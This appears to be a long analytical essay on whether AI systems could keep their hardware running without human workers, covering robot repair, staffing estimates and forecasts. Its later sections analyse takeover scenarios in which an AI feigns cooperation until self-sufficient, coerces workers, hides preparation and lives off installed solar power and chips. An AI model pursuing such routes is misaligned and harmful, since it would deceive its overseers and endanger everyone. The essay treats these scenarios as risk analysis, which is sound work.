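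Throwing the broken servers away would be far too expensive, so an AI would need a workshop to repair them. The earlier estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs was 10 to 20 server repairs a day. Discarding those servers instead would mean losing 3,650 to 7,300 a year, or 29–58% of the cluster.

Robots in the workshop would still need to be dexterous, but their work would be much easier. A fixed arm could hold the server under good light, with no live cables nearby, and try again if it failed. The work would also be less urgent. If each repair took a week, 140 spare servers (about 1% of the cluster) would cover 20 failures a day.

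### Project Natick and the cost of leaving faults alone

Another option is to make repairs unnecessary for years at a time. In spring 2018, in an experiment called Project Natick, Microsoft sank a sealed steel tube of servers 117 feet (36 meters) deep off Scotland's Orkney Islands. The tube contained dry nitrogen, and nobody could enter it to repair the servers.

DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that after 25 months, 6 of the 855 servers in the tube had failed, compared with 8 of 135 similar servers in an ordinary data center. The undersea failure rate was about one-eighth the rate on land, but with so few failures, the true difference could be from about 3-fold to 24-fold.

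Microsoft's team suspected that the main causes were the nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and the absence of people who might bump the equipment. Steady temperatures may also have helped. The experiment can't separate these causes, but the absence of people fits the Microsoft finding that technicians sometimes disturb neighboring links while repairing one.

Microsoft's plan for an unattended data center was to switch off any server that failed and replace all the servers about every five years. The table shows how many would still be working by then if failure rates stayed constant. It also includes the much higher failure rate IBM reported for AI hardware.

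| Hardware | Failures | Still working after five years without repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Natick servers under the sea | 6 of 855 in 25 months | 98% |
| Natick servers on land | 8 of 135 in 25 months | 86% |
| IBM's AI hardware | 2–5% a month | 5–30% |
| The same AI hardware with one-eighth of the failures | 0.25–0.6% a month | 69–86% |

The last row would greatly help an AI that had no repair workers, but it is hypothetical. Natick's servers were ordinary cloud machines. AI chips run hotter and often fail because of memory faults, which nitrogen and the absence of people may do little to prevent.

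Even ordinary servers are expensive to leave unrepaired if one bad part shuts down the whole machine. In *Hyrax*, Lyu, You and colleagues (2023) simulated six years of operation at 66 Microsoft server clusters, with repairs either made as faults occurred or saved up for up to a year. They concluded that sealed and undersea sites run this way would lose too much capacity or need too much extra hardware to make up for it.

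Their remedy, Hyrax, switches off only the faulty memory module, drive or fan and keeps the rest of the server working. In the simulations, it reduced repairs by 50–60% without reducing available capacity. Hyrax can't keep a server running if its motherboard or only network card has failed, so Lyu and colleagues still expected some repairs.

AI servers tolerate faults less well. Wen and colleagues write that when one component fails, the whole machine stops. A fault can also affect other machines. *Morphlux* (2025), a paper on connecting AI chips, describes how Google moves a job that spans several racks off the rack with the failed chip. *Oobleck* (2025) models a data center and estimates that chips able to work around their own faults would reduce the number of replaced processors by a third, or by up to 80% with reprogrammable spare chips attached.

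Microsoft has ended Project Natick. Noelle Walsh, who ran the company's data center operations, told DCD in 2024 that the experiment had worked but that she wasn't building undersea data centers anywhere. In ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*, outside experts said Natick had never been a feasible option for businesses. Lowering the tube and raising it again each took a full day and required a barge with winches and unusually calm seas. An AI could get some of the same benefits on land, because robots, which don't need to breathe, could work in a hall full of nitrogen.

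### Who would rebuild the existing sites?

Owners could convert data centers to robot-friendly designs fairly quickly, because they replace the servers anyway. Lyu and colleagues report that major cloud companies keep servers for at least six years. If an owner replaced a sixth of its racks each year, half would be converted in three years and all in six. Power plants would take much longer, since owners replace the equipment piece by piece and expect the plants to last for decades.

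Owners will pay for these changes only as long as the changes save money. SoftBank's reasons were a shortage of technicians and rising labor costs. Walsh said that Microsoft was considering robots mainly because some new servers will be very heavy, and that the company still needed people.

Redesign helps an AI most if people finish the conversion before the AI loses its workers. Otherwise, robots would have to do it. Removing the old racks would be the easier part, since broken cables wouldn't matter. But the AI would also need a factory to make the new racks, and robots able to install them and connect them to the building's power, cooling and fiber.

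### Many specialized machines

Hong and colleagues prefer small, specialized robots to humanoids because small units that share parts cost less, are easier to repair, and can be added a few at a time. Small robots can also stay inside a rack or travel along a row of racks, and they can work at heights that are awkward for people and humanoids. The researchers don't think the human hand is a good model either. Technicians sometimes pull on a cable to remove a transceiver because their fingers don't fit between the connectors. A narrow gripper fits and disturbs fewer cables.

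Such machines pay off when a task is common. A $50,000 machine costs $5 per job if it does 10,000 jobs, but $2,500 per job if it is needed only twice a year for ten years. A self-sufficient AI would also need separate spare parts for each new kind of machine, and somebody or something that could repair it.

Lee expects companies to keep choosing specialized machines and to hire people for the remaining work, such as unloading driverless trucks. Robots might then do 95–99% of a job, and the company would expand by adding both robots and people. He would therefore see rapid progress in robotics without many humanoids as a sign that people will remain essential.

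Cotra agrees that specialized robots could do a lot of the work, but doubts they could do all of it. She thinks mining, construction, robot repair and handling unexpected problems will need general-purpose robots, which she expects to learn many jobs at once, as language models did.

However, a robot doesn't need a human shape to run general-purpose software. One general model could control a rack robot, a wheel loader and a pair of arms on a cart, and Physical Intelligence's customers already adapt its models to very different machines. For rare jobs, an AI needs a controller that can work out what to do and a body that can reach the place and hold the right tools. In a server hall, a mobile manipulator with interchangeable tools might be enough. The case for humanoids is stronger in an old power plant, where a wheeled base can't climb the ladders and narrow stairs.

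### People with cameras and earpieces

An AI could also use people for the jobs its robots can't do. Cotra proposed a milestone well short of self-sufficiency, in which unskilled workers wear cameras on their heads and an AI tells them through earpieces what to do. The AI would supply the expertise, so the workers wouldn't need to be fab engineers or turbine mechanics. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, but he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

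Google already uses part of this arrangement. When one of its AI servers fails, software tests it for hours. The HardwareDx model uses the results and a map of how the parts connect to diagnose which part is faulty and generate instructions for a technician. For a processor, the instructions are to reseat it first, then replace it, then replace the motherboard. The software tests the server again after each attempt, and an expert takes over if too many attempts fail.

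Google randomly assigned machines to either HardwareDx or its previous system, in which hundreds of hand-written rules chose the repair. HardwareDx shortened the average repair by 18.3% for servers with Nvidia's H100 chips and 16.1% for those with one of Google's own chips. The H100 figure comes from only 225 repairs, and the true reduction could easily be half as large. The model also diagnosed 94% of the H100 cases and 83% of the others automatically, leaving the rest to experts. These results show that an AI can do much of the diagnosis, but Google's technicians already know how to handle the hardware, so the comparison doesn't test whether an AI can guide an unskilled worker.

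A separate trial with novices was less encouraging. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves a series of hands-on tasks. Half could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, and half only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main series, compared with 6.6% of the others, so the AI made no detectable difference to completion. The AI group did tend to get further through the individual steps.

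Novices gained much more from AI when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, but together they suggest that in 2025 AI could teach knowledge more easily than manual skills. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because they could watch someone do the task.

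The laboratory trial is weak evidence about what an AI could do with cameras and earpieces in late 2026. Models are much better now than the ones used in the trial. The participants also had to type questions and upload photographs, while the AI in Cotra's scenario would watch continuously and could interrupt before a mistake.

Using cameras also causes problems. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) tested AI-written instructions with blind people assembling and troubleshooting household products. The participants got fewer than half of the steps right without human help, and lost a lot of time retaking photographs that were out of focus or blocked by their hands. Sighted workers would surely do better, but their hands can also block a head-mounted camera when the AI most needs an image of the part.

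Researchers are working on better guidance. The survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) describes a system called MARMA that recognizes a piece of equipment and matches repair steps to what the wearer sees. According to a second survey, *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a dependable assistant would have to keep its place through interruptions, tell a harmless variation from a real mistake, and find the version of the procedure that applies at that site.

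Workers also improve with practice. Someone who has replaced 200 pump seals under an AI's direction is no longer unskilled. An AI with willing workers and a few months might therefore get good results even if its instructions couldn't make a novice competent on the first day.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions?

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such an AI would need. Cotra thinks millions of robots could plausibly do most of the physical work, with only thousands of people handling the exceptions. Lee thinks the AI would need far more people, probably tens of millions, though he later said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

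Each of them has to assume that robots do almost all of the physical work. Suppose an AI needs as much physical work as ten million people can do. If robots do 99% of it, the rest still takes 100,000 people. To need only 5,000 people, the robots would have to do 99.95%.

Spreading the work across many sites raises the number of people needed. Staffing one post around the clock takes four or five workers, so one post at each of 1,000 sites would take 4,000 to 5,000 people. Cotra's estimate therefore works only if the AI has no more than about a thousand sites and most of them need only one unskilled person at a time.

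Lee's estimate of ten million people requires a much larger economy. If they did only 1% of the work, the total would be enough to occupy a billion people. He could also reach ten million by having crews of 50 at 200,000 sites, where they would spend much of their time waiting. Either is conceivable if an AI needs most of what a modern economy makes, as Lee assumes, but much less so if it needs only one copper mine and a short list of materials.

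Both estimates leave out the people who would support these workers. Other people or robots would have to provide the workers with food, clean water, housing and medical care. Stored food could put off part of this problem.

The number matters to Cotra because it affects how an AI could get its workers. An AI that needed a million people would need the cooperation of a large part of society, but one that needed a few hundred or a few thousand might find enough willing helpers or force people to work. In her January post on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that AI systems might take over the world and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

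### Biological and microscopic machines

Cotra's last alternative would not need most of this machinery. She imagines highly intelligent AI systems directing people and robots in laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. In her January post, she suggests that AIs might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that could reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

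Bacteria show that self-copying machines of this size are physically possible. They build themselves from simple materials, repair much of their own damage and multiply fast. A gram of bacteria that doubled every hour would become a million tonnes in 40 hours, though it would run out of food long before then. A robot fleet that doubled every year would take 40 years to grow by the same factor.

Nobody knows how to make anything like this run an AI. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a laboratory-made genome into an existing bacterial cell, which then reproduced, but they had copied nearly all of the genome from nature. Designing a new organism or machine that could also compute, generate power or build chips would be much harder.

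More modest uses of biology may come sooner. Some copper mines already use bacteria to dissolve metal from low-grade ore. People still pile up the ore, maintain the pumps and refine the copper, so the bacteria replace only one stage of the work.

Cotra thinks it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability, because nobody knows how quickly AI systems far more intelligent than the best scientists could invent radically new technology. She doesn't claim that the route is likely. Lee expects such inventions to take longer. He accepts that smart enough AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

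The record of today's robots can't settle this disagreement. An overheating forearm or a missed connector is a problem of motors, sensors and control, and has almost nothing to do with how hard it is to design a living cell. Neither better robot hands nor a long delay in robotics would show how close microscopic machines are. Progress in designing cells and molecular machines would be much better evidence.

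At first, the AI would still need conventional robots and human workers. They would do the laboratory work and supply the laboratory with electricity, chemicals and working computers until the new machines could replace them.

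## How far robotics would have to advance, and how soon

How capable conventional robots would have to be depends on whether the AI needs them to keep its installed machines running for a few years, to keep them running indefinitely, or to help it grow in number. The thresholds below are for the earlier example of an AI population with a million chips, which would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, including cooling.

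### Thresholds for upkeep and growth

| | Limited upkeep (three years) | Indefinite upkeep | Growth | Robots so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Repairs to servers, links, pumps, breakers and a solar farm | Every manual job from the mine to the data center, including robot repair | The same, plus construction | A few tasks at each kind of site |
| Success per job | 90% for servers, over 99% for shared power and cooling | 99% after retries, with at most one ruinous error in 2,000 jobs on the most complex machines | The same | Over 99% in warehouse picking, 54–65% for cleaning a fiber connector |
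| Time between rescues that only a person can do | 50,000 hours | 5,000 hours | 5,000 hours | No published figure |
| Robot life | 20,000 hours, or a store of spare robots | 2,000 hours at the very least | About 20,000 hours | 1,250 hours of running in Figure's BMW trial |
| Number of robots | About 2,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | Millions | About 66,000 humanoids built in 2025 and 2026 |

The last column holds measured, reported or projected values. All the thresholds are estimates that depend on assumptions about speed, workload and cost.

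The robot numbers are based on each robot working 20 hours a day at a third of human speed. That comes to about 47 hours of human work a week, so one robot replaces roughly one full-time employee, if it can do the whole job. A million chips would need up to 200 server repairs a day, which would keep about 60 robots busy. Supplying 13 terawatt-hours of electricity a year would take 700 to 1,200 more at present staffing rates, including fuel production. The rest of the 2,000 robots would look after cooling and networks and fill in for broken robots.

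Indefinite upkeep takes far more robots because it involves the whole supply chain. Its range, the least certain in the table, assumes 1,000 sites with 100 to 1,000 robots each. The figure for growth, "millions", is Cotra's view of what an AI civilization of reasonable size would need.

Success rates can be surprisingly low when a failed repair costs only one server. If robots botched 10% of 200 repairs a day, they would lose about 6% of the servers each year, and more than 80% would still work after three years. Errors that ruin a machine matter much more in a fab:

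share of machines ruined per year = jobs per machine per year × chance of a ruinous error

If a lithography machine needs 100 maintenance jobs a year, an error rate of one ruinous mistake per 2,000 jobs would destroy 5% of the machines each year. An AI that already had to replace 5% a year because of wear would have to build twice as many replacements.

When robots work without people, how often they need help matters less than whether another robot can provide it. During limited upkeep nobody is making new robots, so any that get permanently stuck can't be replaced. If each robot works 7,000 hours a year and one is lost for every 50,000 hours worked, about two thirds of the fleet would remain after three years. An AI with a working robot factory could sustain ten times as many losses. At that rate, a robot that takes 1,000 hours of labor to build would work an average of 5,000 hours before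 getting permanently stuck, so replacing it would take 0.2 hours of labor per hour worked.

Growth takes labor too. If the fleet grows at a continuous rate *g*, each robot takes *h* hours to build, and each works *H* hours a year, then

share of labor spent on adding robots = g × h / H

Doubling every year means *g* = 0.69. If *H* is 7,000, the share is 10% for a robot that takes 1,000 hours to build and 49% for one that takes 5,000. After repairs and replacements, long-lived robots would have 84% of their time left in the first case and 25% in the second for everything else, including building the new factories.

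Some robots already meet the success threshold. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, puts the success rate of warehouse picking at over 99% and possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims a 99% success rate for humanoid robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed. In a laboratory test, another robot inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds each time.

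The bigger gap is in the range of tasks robots can handle. Rivière and Denain say the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. They found no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on a set of difficult tasks such as using a key, with separate training data for most of the tasks. A self-sufficient AI would need transfer more than a warehouse owner does, because it couldn't ask anyone to collect demonstrations of an unfamiliar repair.

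### How many people AI needs today

Cotra asks how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Nobody seems to have published a count for the whole supply chain, but employment figures allow a rough estimate. The table's figures are for an assumed 50 gigawatts of AI data centers running at 80% of capacity, with 15 gigawatts added each year.

| Part of the chain | Basis | People |
|---|---|---|
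| Data centers | 1 to 2 people per megawatt (assumed) | 50,000–100,000 |
| Electricity | 55 to 90 plant and fuel workers per terawatt-hour, and as many again for the grid (assumed) | 40,000–60,000 |
| Chips | 10–50% (assumed) of an industry with about 2 million employees | 200,000–1 million |
| Mining | 1–2% (assumed) of about 20 million miners | 200,000–400,000 |
| Servers, electrical equipment, construction and transport | Assumed | 500,000–1.5 million |
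| Total | | About 1–3 million |

The mining share is consistent with data centers' demand for copper. At 27 tonnes per megawatt, building 15 gigawatts of new data centers a year would take about 400,000 tonnes of copper annually, a little under 2% of what the world's mines produce.

This total is about a tenth of Cotra's guess of tens of millions, mainly because the table counts only AI's share of each industry's workers. That is a fair way to measure how much work AI takes up, but a mine with only 2% of its workers wouldn't produce 2% of its usual copper output. Counting everyone in chips and mining, along with the many millions who generate and deliver electricity, gives tens of millions.

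Estimating the number of workers from spending gives a similar answer. The world economy produces about $33,000 a year per worker, so if companies spend $700 billion a year on AI infrastructure, that equals the output of about 21 million average workers. The true number is probably lower, because much of the money is profit and workers in this supply chain produce far more than the world average.

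Which workers count as necessary also depends on how long the AI has to keep running. If grid operators disappeared, the AI could lose power within days, but losing the people who cast turbine blades might not affect it for years. Farmers, teachers and doctors matter too, mostly because the other workers need them. Each wider group includes more people whose absence would take longer to do damage, and there is no obvious place to stop.

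So Cotra's guess is a reasonable count of the people in industries that AI couldn't do without, but it probably overstates how many workers robots would have to replace, since an AI could stop making most of what those industries produce for everyone else.

### Would killing everyone be suicide for an AI?

If AI depends on millions of people, then killing them would destroy the AI too. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth suddenly falling over dead. The argument has five premises:

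1. An AI with long-term goals needs to survive in order to pursue them.
2. It runs on electricity and on hardware that wears out. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years.
3. People do essential work in supplying both, and much of their knowledge isn't written down.
4. An AI can't be sure that it could do this work until it has tried.
5. If it tried, people would probably notice.

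An AI that killed everyone without first testing its whole supply chain would therefore be risking its survival on skills it had never used. Cotra accepts that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, writing in January that they would otherwise destroy themselves too.

Only the third premise depends directly on robotics. An earlier essay in Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, supported it by observing that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. One reader suggested banning robots that can do such work, so that computers would still need people. Robots in China now do part of the repair work on live overhead lines, though crews still go with them.

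Better robots would weaken the fourth premise but not remove it. AI Impacts points out that most people have good hands and still find the skills hard to learn. The first two premises would hold no matter how good robots became.

#### The AI could wait, or build robots first

An AI that needs people to keep its hardware running has a reason to cooperate with them, but only until it has secured its supply chain. A patient AI could cooperate until then, so its need for people would delay the danger rather than remove it. The length of the delay depends largely on progress in robotics.

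AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI preparing to become self-sufficient, because running a chip factory or a power grid is much harder to hide than a deceptive motive. Cotra likewise thinks that people could watch for such steps. But companies may do the preparing themselves. If chipmakers and utilities hand their maintenance to robots to save money, the AI would get all the practice it needs without doing anything suspicious.

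An AI could also persuade or force people to keep working while it learned. AI Impacts considers this much harder than winning over a small group, because the necessary workers are spread around the world. It would be easier if the AI directed the work, because fewer of the workers would need to be experts.

#### The AI could live on what is installed

One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it overstated the obstacles because it never considered how an AI would try to get around them. One way would be to rely on equipment that is already installed. The public grid would probably fail within days or weeks without people, but a solar farm with batteries might keep running if the AI could disconnect it from the grid. A farm the size of Darden in California could power about 170,000 AI chips.

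The chips would also last longer than it first appears if the AI could manage with fewer of them. At the 2–5% monthly failure rate that IBM reported, a million chips with no repairs would take 7 to 19 years to dwindle to 10,000 working ones. That assumes the failure rate stays constant and the power and cooling keep working. Old chips may fail faster, but robots could take good parts from broken servers, and there are millions more chips in homes and offices.

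Those years would give the AI time to learn. It could also try simpler ways of making chips, since modern fabs are designed more for low cost than for simplicity. An electron beam can draw very fine patterns directly on a wafer without an EUV machine, but it is extremely slow. At a typical beam strength, one layer of a wafer takes about 24 days, so the 20 finest layers take 16 months. Making the 1,700 wafers a year needed to maintain a population of a million chips would take about 2,300 such machines. An AI with plenty of time and working robots could conceivably do this, though no chipmaker would choose to.

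This reply seriously weakens the claim that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI. Killing everyone would still be an enormous gamble, but an AI that started with enough robots to repair itself and build more would have years to succeed. The claim still holds for an AI with no robots at all.

#### The AI might not care

An AI without long-term goals might not mind being destroyed. AI Impacts answers that such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone, since the usual argument is that it would want their resources for its long-term goals. But it acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide. An AI might also have a goal it could complete before its hardware failed, like Vermeer's hypothetical AI. Neither possibility depends on progress in robotics.

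### Could an AI build its robots in a year?

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that an AI would have to wait "around 1 year" for the robots and their industry to be built. The post assumes a world without superintelligence or nanotechnology, in which an AI gains control of one country through human puppets, has robots build more robots, and then attacks everyone else. It names chip fabs as the main difficulty and gives no calculation for the estimate.

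The best check on that figure is Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), also for Epoch AI. They asked how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money was no obstacle.

Building a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant can be converted in 6 to 10 months. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. The world now makes only enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of them went to humanoids. Other parts, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful.

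Making 10 million humanoids in a year would take 200 times the output projected for 2026. Among the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière collected, American synthetic rubber grew fastest during the Second World War. Its output grew 4.65-fold a year, and the industry took four years to build. They think that three years after demand surges, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

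Fabs take even longer, three to five years from the start of construction to full production, and Binder's first doubling of electricity generation takes about four years.

One year is therefore much too short to build what the LessWrong post describes, a robot industry comparable in size to the whole world economy. In the post's scenario, the industry must also stay hidden for part of that year, preferably underground. That would be hard, because Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 construction workers.

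A year is more plausible for a small AI population in a country that already has fabs and power plants. The present supply of reducers would be enough for a few hundred thousand robots, and factories could be ready in time if construction went well. The robots would still have to learn every job, and the fabs would still need parts from abroad.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion and leave out robots that build robots. A very capable AI could probably beat their dates, but it would still have to wait for precision machines to be made, installed and tested. A more realistic range for a large robot industry is therefore three to ten years after robots become good enough.

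### The forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Cotra expects AI research to speed up first. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that AIs will be able to do AI research on their own, even if badly, within a couple of years. After another couple of years they could contribute more to progress than human researchers do, and within a year of that, people might only slow the work down. That leaves about half of her ten years for everything physical. She expects the resulting AIs to learn new skills from far less data, so the remaining work would mostly be building and installing enough robots. She doubts that regulation, habit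 or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

Her schedule is tight but physically possible. If robots became good enough in 2031, Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest that factories could be making millions of them a year by 2034. Whether robots could also take over every mine and fab by 2036 is much less certain.

Lee's reasons are almost entirely about hardware. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He expects the hardware to take much longer, because building physical things requires capital, factories and regulatory approval. Brooks likewise writes that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

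Much of the disagreement between Lee and Cotra comes from how many robots are needed. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to at least 100 million robots. If a million were enough, production could require six or seven fewer doublings, saving 7 to 13 years if output doubled every one to two years. Lee's forecast would then be much closer to Cotra's, though he would still be unconvinced that a good prototype was coming.

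Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of the scenario *AI 2027*, holds a view closer to Cotra's. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez, he argued that superintelligent AIs could use today's best robots to weld, drive screws and build things. Binder's timetable starts only when AI can do all human cognitive work, and he leaves open whether that will be in 2030 or 2050.

Other forecasts cover only part of what self-sufficiency requires. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have answered *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. They have also answered several questions about household and building robots, including those listed in *Questions by exmateriae* and an older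 one from Metaculus (2024).

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Median or current estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | Spring 2026 | 2050 among experts, 2047 among superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Robots build a PC on their own | June 2026 | August 2030 | Metaculus |
| Robots build a small house on their own | December 2026 | August 2032 | exmateriae |
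| A reliable, general household robot | October 2025 | August 2032 | Metaculus |

The panel's dates apply if the milestone is reached before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Their date for non-physical work alone is more than ten years after Cotra's date for the whole supply chain. The experts may be too cautious. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

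The robot forecasts are much earlier. A robot that could build a small house alone would have to dig, lift, saw, wire and plumb, which covers a lot of the work in compute infrastructure. If it arrived in 2032, Lee's prototype would be close. But only 16 people had answered that question, and only 19 had answered the one about PCs. A robot that can build a house once also may not do it reliably.

### What would change their minds

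Lee and Cotra each named things to watch over the next two or three years. The table sets them against the evidence from 2026.

| What to watch | Who named it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoids | Both | Over 38,000 shipped in nine months, up from about 16,000 in all of 2025 |
| Cost | Lee | Small humanoids sell for around $13,500, but the parts for a Digit cost about $150,000 |
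| Ease of repair | Lee | Almost no public data |
| Quality of robot hands | Cotra | Better touch sensors, but no standard measurements over time |
| General-purpose control | Cotra | Human recordings raised Figure's success in unfamiliar homes from 8% to 56% |
| Automation of AI's supply chain | Cotra | 48% more driverless mining trucks in a year, and twice as many tasks for Lam's fab robot |
| Number of people AI still needs | Cotra | No published count |

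Cotra said that stagnation in general-purpose robotics would push her forecast for the robot route later, but the field clearly hasn't stagnated. She also wanted to see automation take over more of the supply chain by any method. It did in mines and fabs, though mostly in tasks where robots were already strong.

The number of humanoids is harder to interpret. Lee said a rapid takeoff would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. Shipments did take off, but he meant robots that companies could use in more and more jobs. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) found that production rose tenfold in 2025 while real-world use rose by just 10%. In the first half of 2026, fewer than one in five new humanoids went to factories and warehouses. Denain and Rivière consider the present growth rate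 anomalous because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

Lee said rapid progress in robotics without humanoids would confirm his view, and driverless trucks and Lam's maintenance robot fit that description. Some of the evidence that would move him toward Cotra's view also appeared in 2026.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect the cost to keep falling. By July 2026 they gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will go on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% the previous October. They also gave an 80% chance that an organization or state will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031, according to exmateriae's question list. A project of that size would help show why good robot hands don't exist yet, a question Cotra raises.

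Lee's case depends most on ease of repair, which is also the indicator with the least evidence, although AgiBot could probably supply some from its fleet.
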